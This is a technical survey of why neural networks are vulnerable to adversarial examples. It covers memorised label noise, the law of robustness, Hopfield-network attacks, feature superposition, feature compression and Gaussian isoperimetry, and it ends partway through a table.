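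Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. For each architecture, they identified the training images that all 60 networks misclassified, each at its peak robust accuracy. Out of 50,000 images, there were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest network. Larger networks can learn most of the images that smaller ones misclassify, so bad labels cannot be the main reason the smaller ones fail.

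The theory uses inputs made of several patches. One patch contains a feature that determines the label, and the rest contain Gaussian noise. In most inputs this feature is u, which the student can learn. In a few it is v, which the student cannot learn because its weights are constrained to be zero along v. For those few inputs, only the noise patches affect the student's output, so the labels are effectively random for the student.

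The student learns u first, and the gradients from inputs with u fade. The remaining gradients come from inputs with v, and the student can reduce its loss on these only by memorising their noise. An attacker cannot erase u from a new input, but the ℓ∞ budget exceeds the typical noise in a coordinate, so the attacker can add a memorised noise pattern that outweighs u. Lee and Chung prove that adversarial training without unlearnable inputs gives a robust error close to 0 on new inputs with u. Including a few unlearnable inputs, at most a small multiple of log d, where d is the dimension, raises this error to at least about one half. The theorem requires d to be at least roughly the square of the number of training inputs.

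A confident teacher makes no difference, because its predictions on the unlearnable inputs have almost exactly the same effect on the student as hard labels. A teacher that assigns each class a 50% probability on those inputs removes most of this effect, and the student's robust error stays close to 0 for longer than the other students take to memorise the noise.

During training, the attacker can perturb only the patch with the feature, whereas the test attacker can perturb every patch. This assumption makes memorisation easier than in real adversarial training, because training doesn't penalise the student for putting weight on the noise patches. Lee and Chung argue that failure even in this idealised setting shows that the teacher's supervision is the cause, but the setting also removes the penalty that would normally limit those weights.

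Their experiments on photographs do not have this restriction. They replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones and trained ResNet-18 students. As the share of unlearnable images grew, robust test accuracy fell under adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but stayed stable with an uncertain teacher. The uncertain teacher's student never reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images, which is consistent with it not fitting the unlearnable ones.

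Lee and Chung also compared two teachers across five distillation methods, measuring a teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions on unlearnable images. For ten classes, entropy ranges from 0 to about 2.3. These are the averages over the five methods:

| Teacher's entropy | Student's standard accuracy | Student's final robust accuracy | Fall in robust accuracy from its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
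| 0.059 | 84.3% | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| 1.882 | 85.1% | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that entropy caused the gap. Across a larger collection of public models, however, the student's robust accuracy correlated positively with entropy on unlearnable images and negatively with the teacher's own robust accuracy.

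### How steep an exact fit must be

To fit random labels, a model must learn a function that changes quickly from one training point to the next, unless it has a great many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) formalized this in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They call a function smooth if its Lipschitz constant L is small, where L is the largest ratio between a change in the function's output and the ℓ2 length of the change in its input.

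The theorem concerns n independent examples in d dimensions, scaled so that inputs have a length of about 1, and models with p parameters of at most polynomial size whose outputs vary smoothly with those parameters. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain random noise with variance σ². The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them is nearly constant over most of the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians, uniform distributions on spheres and mixtures of these all qualify. With high probability, every model whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − τ then has

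L ≥ (τ/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of ±1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L cannot take both values on sizeable shares of the inputs, and at least one value has a probability below about exp(−d/L²). About half the labels are +1 and half are −1, so the function fits all n of them with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

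A dataset the size of MNIST has n = 60,000 examples and d = 784 input dimensions. If we ignore constant factors, a model with 60,000 parameters, one per example, can have enough freedom to fit random labels, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 28. At that slope, the output can go from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.07. The bound falls to 10 with 470,000 parameters and to 1 with 47 million, which is nd.

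A smooth fit exists with about nd parameters. Random training points on a sphere are almost certainly at least a distance of 1 apart, so one can place a gentle bump of the right height on each point. The sum of these bumps is a smooth function that only memorises the training examples. It equals 0 at a typical new input, which lies outside all the bumps.

The law depends on noise in the labels. If the labels follow a smooth rule exactly, a small model may represent that rule, and no lower bound applies. The lower bound also disappears if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Copying a large network into a small one gives at most a logarithmic improvement, because the theorem covers the small network too.

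The law bounds the function's steepest slope anywhere, L, not the share of inputs that are vulnerable. A function can be steep near noisy training points and nowhere else, as in Peng and Yang's analysis, and few new inputs may be close enough for a perturbation to reach one of those points. Bubeck and Sellke point out that an exact fit can have an exponentially small average squared gradient. A small L does guarantee robustness for confident predictions, because if a model's output differs from the decision boundary value by m, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than m/L can change its prediction.

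Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compared the law with adversarial training experiments on MNIST from 2018. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If MNIST effectively has between 15 and 150 dimensions, nd is between 1 and 10 million. They call this comparison highly speculative because the experiments used ℓ∞ attacks and measured robust accuracy on test images instead of slope. By similar reasoning, they suggested that robust ImageNet networks might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while networks at the time had at most about a billion.

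*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, a smooth fit may need only a number of parameters proportional to n. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives the corresponding bound as order n^(1/d), which is barely above 1 for 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions. It also surveys work that extends the original law to common classification losses.

### From steepness to distance from the boundary

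A Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness. Predicted labels jump at the decision boundary, and multiplying a network's scores by ten makes them ten times steeper without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability S, which is the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction. S is more closely related to the share of vulnerable inputs, because at least half of all inputs lie within 2S of a changed prediction. Whether such a change is an error still depends on the true label.

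Their main result assumes isoperimetry, a finite set of classifiers and at least some unavoidable error, for instance from label noise. If p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of the parameter count, and p is at least n, then any classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest achievable test error has a stability of at most about

√(p/(nd)).

A classifier with about as many parameters as examples therefore has a stability of at most about 1/√d, and a stability near 1 requires about nd parameters. A related theorem covers infinite families, such as ordinary neural networks, using the average score margin divided by the score's Lipschitz constant.

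If the inputs form a single cloud and the classifier assigns a sizeable share of it to each class, isoperimetry implies that the average distance to the boundary is of order 1/√d, regardless of the number of parameters. Larger distances require several separate clouds, a case that von Berg and colleagues say their result also covers.

They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and between 128 and 2,048 neurons per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as well as convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared had at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated stability by enlarging adversarial perturbations step by step until the prediction changed. Stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy, but the usual measures of weight size did not follow this trend. On MNIST, networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1 behaved similarly.

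These trends agree with the theory but do not test its formula, which gives only an upper limit on stability. The networks also trained on the datasets' own labels, so these results do not show whether width would help as much with random labels. In a further test on Gaussian data with a linear rule, when the variance was small, stability rose with width and then levelled off, but at larger variances the widest networks became less stable.

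### Random memories and examples with a hidden pattern

Hopfield networks allow a more exact comparison between random and structured data. They store patterns of N entries, each +1 or −1, and recover them from corrupted versions. The overlap between two patterns is the average product of their entries, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. Each possible pattern has an energy, roughly

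−N × the sum over stored patterns of (overlap)^k,

and the network changes entries to lower it. The original network has k = 2 and can store about 0.14N random patterns. Dense Hopfield networks have a larger k, and their capacity grows like N^(k−1).

If the stored patterns are random, a network can at best retrieve one of them. With too many patterns, it enters a spin-glass phase, in which it settles on spurious patterns that depend on all the stored ones but match none of them.

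Thériault and Tantari (2024) studied the structured case in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*. Their teacher is a source of data, unlike the teacher in distillation. It is a dense Hopfield network that generates noisy examples from its one hidden pattern. The student stores the examples and searches for the pattern.

With little noise, every example resembles the hidden pattern, so the student can recover the pattern by aligning with the examples. This is accurate example retrieval. With more noise, each example has almost no overlap with the pattern, but a student with enough examples can still recover it by combining the weak signal in each. This is signal retrieval. With high noise and too few examples, the student may instead memorise a single example that is uninformative about the pattern. This is inaccurate example retrieval.

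These are phases in the strict sense, defined in the limit of infinite N. As the number of examples relative to N^(k−1) increases, the student's overlap with the hidden pattern jumps at the transition to signal retrieval if k is 3 or more, and rises continuously if k = 2. Thériault and Tantari argue that when the noise is high and the student knows the teacher's k and noise level, this transition coincides with the one at which random stored patterns produce a spin glass. Below this transition, the teacher's examples are statistically so close to random patterns that the student cannot recover the hidden pattern from them.

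An attacker can exploit a student for which signal retrieval and inaccurate example retrieval are both stable. Thériault and Tantari analysed a teacher with k = 2 and a student with a larger even k. The student starts from the hidden pattern, but the attacker has replaced a share ε of the entries with those of a single stored example. The starting overlap is 1 − ε with the hidden pattern and ε with the example. A student at zero temperature, meaning that it only ever lowers its energy, returns to the hidden pattern if

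ε^(k−1) < c·(1 − ε)^(k−1),

where c is proportional to the number of examples and also depends on the teacher's noise. All the examples together pull the student towards the hidden pattern, while the attacker relies on the pull of one.

For k = 4 and c = 1, the attack succeeds once ε exceeds one half. With an eighth as many examples, this threshold falls to one third. Replacing entries at random almost never works, because random entries have almost no overlap with any stored example.

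Simulations with N = 1,024 and k = 4 agreed well with the formula when the attacker used a typical example. The formula was a decent approximation for the example most similar to the hidden pattern. In separate simulations with N = 512 and k = 3, the overlaps matched the predicted phases. The student had to start near the predicted solution in these simulations because it could get stuck from a random start.

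This attack fails in accurate example retrieval, because a student that moves to a stored example has in effect found the hidden pattern. Thériault and Tantari use this to explain Krotov and Hopfield's earlier finding that dense Hopfield networks classifying real data were much more robust when they stored whole prototypes than when they stored features. On this account, memorising examples is harmful only if the examples poorly represent what the network should recognise.

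The perturbations in this model are large. An unrelated example already agrees with the hidden pattern on half its entries, so replacing half of the entries changes about a quarter of them. The model also has only one hidden pattern, so the attacker has no second class to target. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) includes these results and extends the teacher-student approach to restricted Boltzmann machines, a related type of network that can learn several patterns. In these machines, a student's success in learning uncorrelated patterns does not depend on how many there are.

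### What else changes when labels are random

Randomising labels leaves the inputs unchanged and rules out predictive patterns as the source of any added vulnerability. But networks take longer to fit wrong labels than correct ones, so networks trained on the two kinds of labels may not match in both training error and training time. Wrong labels also weaken the signal, as in the averaging calculation, so part of the extra vulnerability may come from a smaller signal weight instead of more memorised noise. Lee and Chung's mixed training sets have a similar problem, because each unlearnable image replaces a learnable one.

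Replacing the inputs with random ones changes even more, because it removes clusters and shared low-variance directions, both of which affect a classifier's vulnerability even when every label is correct.

The damage from added label noise also doesn't show how much memorisation contributes to ordinary adversarial examples. Networks trained normally on a dataset's usual labels are already very fragile, and Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels was not enough to make them robust. A transfer test could help separate the causes. One could train two networks on the same images with different random label errors, then attack one and try the same perturbations on the other. Perturbations that exploit memorised label errors should mostly fail on the second network, while those that exploit predictive patterns should often fool both.

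## Features that share dimensions

More training examples reduce memorised noise but do not add dimensions to a network. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so its features still overlap even with more examples.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a hidden layer produces a vector h of n numbers. Each feature i in the input adds aᵢvᵢ to h, where aᵢ is the feature's strength and vᵢ is a direction of length 1. A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives

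vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is called interference, and it is the spurious component in this section. It would vanish if all the directions were at right angles, but an n-dimensional space has room for only n such directions.

On ordinary inputs the interference stays small because most features are absent. A network can also remove small false readings with a negative bias followed by a ReLU.

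An attacker can get past both safeguards by slightly changing many features other than the target. If m features each overlap the target direction by c, and the attacker raises each of them by δ, the target's reading rises by m·c·δ. If the changes have random signs instead, the reading typically moves by only c·δ·√m. With m = 100, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the coordinated changes add 0.5 to the reading, and the random ones move it by about 0.05. A bias of −0.2 would suppress the random change but leave 0.3 of the coordinated one.

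The reading has a weight of 1 on the target feature and c on each of the m others, so its spurious-to-signal ratio is c√m, which is 1 in this example. An ℓ∞ attacker does better, because the spurious weights sum to m·c, which is ten times the weight on the target. More generally, if M features share n dimensions, the squared ratio averages at least M/n − 1 over the features, however the network arranges them. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square ratio is therefore at least 2.

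These calculations assume that an attacker can change each feature separately. That is true in toy models whose inputs are the features themselves. In an image network, the attacker changes pixels, and one pixel may affect many features.

The dense mixture that Allen-Zhu and Li found also consists of many small responses to other features, but it arises in networks with enough neurons for every feature. With superposition, the network can avoid overlap only by giving up some features.

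### Controlling superposition in an autoencoder

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy model adapted from Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The model is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a narrower layer. Each input x has 100 feature values, the hidden layer h = Wx has 20 numbers, and the output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions.

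The experimenter controls the amount of superposition indirectly, through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. If features are usually present, interference causes frequent errors, so the model represents only some of them. Two overlapping features rarely occur together if features are usually absent, so the model can reduce its overall error by representing more of them.

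To measure superposition, Gorton and Lewis added up the squared lengths of the columns of W and divided by the number of hidden dimensions. A represented feature's column has a length of roughly 1 and a dropped feature's has a length near 0, so the result is approximately the number of represented features per dimension. It would be 5 if the model represented all 100 features at length 1.

They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature appeared from 100% of inputs down to 10%. They then attacked the models with ℓ2 perturbations a tenth as long as an average input and measured the damage to the reconstruction. As sparsity rose, the number of features per dimension and the vulnerability both increased. In a rerun of the 2022 experiment with its original attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

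With the newer attack, vulnerability dropped temporarily when the models arranged their features in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis have no explanation for this dip, but they conjecture that some arrangements are safer than others with the same number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis use the term "phase transition" for two changes in how the models in this experiment arrange features as sparsity varies. Superposition begins when each feature is absent from about 41% of inputs, and the models move beyond antipodal pairs at about 75%. They do not show that either change becomes a jump in any limit, or that the share of vulnerable inputs has a threshold at the same points.

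Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser models look safer, because fewer of their ReLUs are active and able to pass on an attack. A second confound, which is harder to dismiss, is that models with more superposition also respond to more features, because the hidden layer always has 20 dimensions. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of overlap from that of the number of features.

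To test the reverse direction, Gorton and Lewis made new autoencoders more robust by training them on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In a pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice the average overlap of the robust one. The adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so adversarial training must have improved something that this measure doesn't capture.

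### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a model drop its non-robust features. Elimadi used the same autoencoder and counted a feature as dropped if its column in W was shorter than 0.01.

For the main test, he made 30 of the 100 features robust by multiplying their values by 6 and the other 70 non-robust by multiplying theirs by 0.2. He then trained models at sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity, while the ordinarily trained model dropped none at the two highest. Adversarial training left 30 features in 20 dimensions, which is still superposition, but with 1.5 features per dimension instead of the 5 that the ordinarily trained model had at those two sparsities.

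The experiment's setup makes the exact match less surprising. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly five to seven times the largest value a non-robust feature could take. An attack could therefore overwrite any non-robust feature but change a robust one by only a fraction of its value. Dropping the non-robust features also barely increased the squared error that the model was minimising. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features that are both easy to overwrite and of little use in reducing the error, but not what happens to a fragile feature that the model needs, such as the weak coordinates in the data of Tsipras and colleagues.

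Elimadi also ran the experiment on data in which all 100 features had the same distribution, so none was more robust than another. Adversarial training still dropped more features than ordinary training at all four sparsities, which suggests that a model may drop features just to reduce interference. He chose those sparsities because the difference between the two kinds of training was consistent in that range. Both kinds of model dropped most features at a sparsity of 0.7 or below and kept all of them at 0.98 or above.

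### How the arrangement of features shapes an attack

The autoencoder has no classes, so an attack on it can increase the error but cannot produce a wrong label. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies a toy classifier for which the true label can always be computed. Each input contains some numbers that are evidence for each of k classes, and the true class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. The network compresses the input linearly into m hidden numbers and computes the k class scores from them. If m is smaller than k, the class directions have to overlap.

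A three-class example with two hidden dimensions shows how this produces an error. Let the class directions be

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (1, −1)/√2,

and let the evidence for the three classes be 0.4, 0.5 and 0. The network correctly chooses class 2. If an attacker adds 0.08 to the evidence for class 3, the scores become about 0.46, 0.44 and 0.01, and the network chooses class 1. Class 2 still has the most evidence, so this is a real error, and the attacker caused it by changing a class that is neither the true one nor the predicted one. Had v₃ been (1, 1)/√2, the same change would have raised the first two scores equally and left their order alone.

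In general, the strongest ℓ2 perturbation that moves the network from class s towards class t changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

wᵢ·(wₜ − wₛ),

where wᵢ is the direction along which the network reads class i. The overlaps between the class directions therefore determine both the sign and the size of every change.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with perturbations from a standard gradient attack, counting an attack as successful only if the network's predicted class changed and the true label did not. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual perturbations was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When there were as many dimensions as classes (m = k), the network learned class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried.

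They also measured robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 for different numbers of classes per hidden dimension:

| Hidden dimensions | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

This experiment can separate the effect of overlap from the effect of the number of features better than the autoencoder can. Eight classes in two dimensions give 11.1% robust accuracy, while ten classes in five dimensions give 87.2%, so the number of classes alone does not explain the vulnerability. Robust accuracy falls steeply but gradually as crowding increases, and the table shows no sign of a critical ratio.

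### Why attacks transfer

Rotating all of a network's hidden directions together leaves the overlaps between them unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two networks related by such a rotation have the same best attack directions in input space. They use this result to explain why attacks transfer between networks. If the data force separately trained networks into the same arrangement of features, an attack on one should work on the other.

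To test it, they varied which classes' evidence tended to occur together. In one version, all evidence was independent. In another, the classes came in pairs that were active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours were often active together. Networks benefit when features that occur together don't interfere, so the correlations limit how the features can be arranged.

| Correlations in the data | Similarity of overlaps between networks (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
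|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

An independent replication in 2026 found the same three patterns: attacks follow the overlaps, robust accuracy falls with crowding, and transfer rises with the similarity of the arrangements. The effect sizes differed from the original, however. With four classes per dimension, for example, robust accuracy in the replication was 18.7% in two dimensions and 30.1% in five. Five dimensions did not consistently give higher robust accuracy than two at the same level of crowding, so the advantage of wider layers in the original table may depend on details of the training and the attack. Robust accuracy was still higher with ten classes in five dimensions (70.5%) than with eight classes in two (18.7%).

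The replication also included a stricter baseline for the match between predicted and actual attacks. A random direction has a similarity of about 0 to the predicted one, but random directions that happened to fool the network had a similarity of 0.64 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.21 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When there are few dimensions, any direction that fools the network will therefore partly match the prediction, so the match in the larger model is more convincing.

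The two sets of experiments gave different results for paired features. The original networks placed the directions of the two features at right angles. The networks in the replication did so only when the hidden layer was wide enough. When it was too narrow, the two directions moved towards each other and could merge. Correlations still determined the arrangement, but they did not always keep features that occur together apart.

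### Evidence from image classifiers

Many trained networks have fewer dimensions than outputs. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096. Stevinson and colleagues therefore looked for the same effects in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a layer of m numbers before the class scores and trained the whole network from scratch.

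For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, where agreement is guaranteed. These are the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255:

| Width of inserted layer | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
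|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation rises as the layer gets narrower, as the theory predicts. The same happened on three other image datasets and in two other kinds of network. Part of the rise is unavoidable, however. If the inserted layer has only two numbers, every attack moves a point in a plane, and a successful attack has to move it towards the target class, so the effects on other classes cannot differ much from the prediction.

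The robust accuracies are a bigger problem for the theory. Giving every class its own dimension eliminated adversarial examples in the toy classifier, but here it reduced the average overlap to a fifth and raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, the network with the narrowest layer still classified 20% correctly under attack, compared with 15% for the network with the widest.

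Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the layer narrowed, along with standard accuracy, while robust accuracy hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from this, perhaps rightly, that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of reduced capacity. Overlap between class directions influenced which classes an attack affected as it progressed, but the same numbers show that it did not determine how vulnerable these networks were. Overlap in earlier layers may still matter, since the experiment did not control it.

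Such effects can also occur without an inserted layer, because weight decay makes networks concentrate their activity in fewer dimensions. In a vision transformer with 384 dimensions, stronger weight decay reduced the number needed to capture 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This result again concerns the pattern of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

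The consistent arrangement of classes also depends on how difficult the task is for the network. Separately trained copies of networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly, for example by placing cat closer to dog. Stevinson and colleagues then fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on more than 14 million other images. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, spaced the classes about evenly, and put them in a different order in each training run. Shared overlaps between classes are therefore less likely to explain why adversarial examples transfer between strong pretrained networks.

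Gorton and Lewis examined networks' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. More superposition should make this reconstruction harder. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the reconstruction error at a fixed number of active directions fell as the budget used in adversarial training increased.

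They take this as evidence that robustness reduces superposition, and say they can think of no other reason for it. Another possible reason is that a robust network keeps less information about its input. Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy, and activations that carry less information should be easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap as much as before.

They also counted active directions during attacks. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 on average, a single-step attack 128 and a multi-step attack 351. The large increase under the multi-step attack is consistent with an attacker nudging many features at once. But the autoencoders learned from ordinary images and might need more directions to rebuild any unusual activity, which weakens this evidence.

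No one has tested whether reducing superposition in a trained image network, with everything else unchanged, improves robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody has a method for doing this, and that without one they can't say how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary, and they describe its role in large models as a conjecture. Larger models have more dimensions but also represent more features, so it is unclear whether their features are more or less crowded.

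### A language model with fewer active features

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) examines the question in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi continued the model's training on a billion tokens of text, once normally and once with small perturbations to the vectors that represent the input tokens. Attacks that perturbed these vectors increased the loss by 1.64 in the normally trained model and by 0.36 in the model trained with perturbations.

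The robust model's activity was slightly easier to reconstruct with a sparse autoencoder, with 2.7% less error than the ordinary model's. The robust model also used fewer features. When completing a sentence with the right one of two names, it had 1,196 active features, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary model. Both models did this task almost perfectly, so the difference does not come from one of them failing at it.

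Both changes agree in direction with the toy models, but their sizes are hard to reconcile with a simple relation, since the damage from attacks fell by 78% and the reconstruction error by less than 3%. Either reconstruction error is a poor measure of superposition, or most of the robustness came from something else. Elimadi also points out that adversarial training can expand a model's set of features, citing *Superposition as Lossy Compression* by Bereska and colleagues (2025). If so, the drop from 100 features to 30 in the autoencoder is not a general rule.

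The study's main question was whether simpler representations make a model's computation simpler. Elimadi measured this by the number of internal connections required to reproduce a given share of the model's performance on the name task:

| Share of performance reproduced | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
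| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed far fewer connections for a nearly complete reproduction, but not for a rougher one. A model with fewer active features can therefore still spread part of its computation over just as many connections. All four robust models that passed the checks showed the advantage at 90% and 95% reproduction, as did a pair trained on a different body of text. These results are separate from the question of vulnerability, but they are a reason not to treat sparse-autoencoder results as a measure of how tangled a network is overall.

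### Feature compression as a rival explanation

According to the superposition explanation, networks are vulnerable because their features share too few dimensions. A rival theory is that they are vulnerable because they throw away information. *Trust but Verify* (2019), an early version of this theory, starts from the fact that an MNIST classifier turns 784 pixel values into ten class scores. Many different changes to the pixels have the same effect on those scores, so an attacker can look for the smallest change.

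*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into theorems about matrices. Its simplest theorem concerns d training points in d dimensions, each with its own label. Every coordinate is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, so each point has length about √d and any two are about √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest training point can withstand any perturbation shorter than about half that distance, √(2d)/2.

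The network in the theorem is linear and fits the training points exactly, giving each point a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. The score for the last class must be 0 at the other d − 1 points, which span all but one of the d dimensions, so its weight vector must lie along the one remaining direction. The last training point has a length of about √d, but its component along that direction has a typical length of only 1. Moving the point by about 1 along this direction reduces its score for the last class to 0, and a further small step gives another class a score of 1.

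The length of this perturbation is typically about 2, however large d is. For d = 3,072, the nearest-point classifier withstands changes of up to about 39. The network's robustness is smaller by a factor of order √d. Gao and colleagues call this compression because the network classifies using one of the d directions that make up the point, whereas the nearest-point classifier uses them all. The weight vector is almost at right angles to the point it is supposed to recognise.

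They use the same example to reject the explanation that networks are fragile merely because chosen perturbations are more effective than random ones. That gap is also of order √d for the nearest-point classifier, but the network is less robust than that classifier to both kinds of perturbation.

The theorem's result depends largely on its assumptions. Fitting d points exactly in d dimensions leaves the network no freedom, which is why each point has only a small part that the others do not share. With half as many points, that part would have length about √(d/2). By a similar calculation, the linear network with the smallest weights could then withstand a perturbation of about 28 in 3,072 dimensions, not far below 39. Gao and colleagues also prove theorems for deeper networks, nonlinear networks and numbers of points that grow exponentially with d, so this objection applies to the simplest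 case but may not apply to the others.

They report that their theory closely matches the behaviour of trained networks, including some for ImageNet. Such a match would support the claim that networks' decisions depend on few directions, but it would not rule out the other explanations, because memorised noise and dense mixtures also turn a network's weights away from the signal.

The dependence on dimension also has possible explanations other than compression. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures, vulnerability to small perturbations grows as the square root of the input dimension even before training, when the network has not yet learned which features to keep or discard. The image-resolution experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* leave open whether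 attacks get easier with dimension because of the geometry of the data or the structure of the networks.

Compression can also be harmless. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network could add up the evidence for each class and discard everything else. This would reduce a long input to k totals without causing any mistakes, because the true label depends only on those totals. Compression causes errors when it discards information that the label depends on. Adversarial examples can also occur without compression. Narang and colleagues' model takes a single number as input, so there is nothing to compress, but it still has an adversarial example beside every training point.

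So the title's claim that compression is *the* root cause does not follow. A student abstract by the same group has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some forms of compression make networks fragile. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues studied networks that are easy to compress because their activity is concentrated in a few neurons or directions. They showed that this concentration can create a few highly sensitive directions that an attacker can use. In their experiments, the weakness persisted under adversarial training and when networks were reused for new tasks. It also contributed to universal adversarial examples, in which one perturbation works on many inputs.

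## When almost every input is close to an error

The theories so far explain where a model's errors come from. A theorem from geometry explains why an attacker can reach those errors, whatever their origin, for some distributions of inputs. For these distributions, in many dimensions, any set of errors with a noticeable probability lies close to almost every input, so a model can be right 99% of the time and still be vulnerable nearly everywhere.

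### How a small region can be near everything

Suppose that each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, and that a model gets a share μ of inputs wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t)

of inputs lie within an ℓ2 distance of tσ from an error. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33. The inequality assumes nothing about the model or the shape of the error region. It is exact when the errors are all the inputs on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). Any other region with the same probability has at least as many inputs within any given distance.

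When the error rate is 1%, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ. These distances are the same in any number of dimensions d, but a typical input has a length of about σ√d. A distance of 4.65σ is therefore about 8% of a typical input's length in 3,072 dimensions and 1.2% in 150,528, the size of a 224 × 224 colour image.

A model can't avoid this by keeping all its errors in one small ball, because nearly all inputs are about equally far from any given point. A ball large enough to contain a few inputs is therefore close to nearly all the others. For example, with σ = 1 and d = 3,072, if the ball is centred on a typical input, the other inputs lie about 78.4 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.87. The ball needs a radius of about 76.4 to contain 1% of inputs, and 99% of inputs lie within about 80.4 of the centre, which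 is only 4 beyond the ball's surface.

Lowering the error rate helps, but slowly. The table gives the distance within which at least half of inputs have an error, as a share of a typical input's length:

| Error rate | Distance in noise units | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
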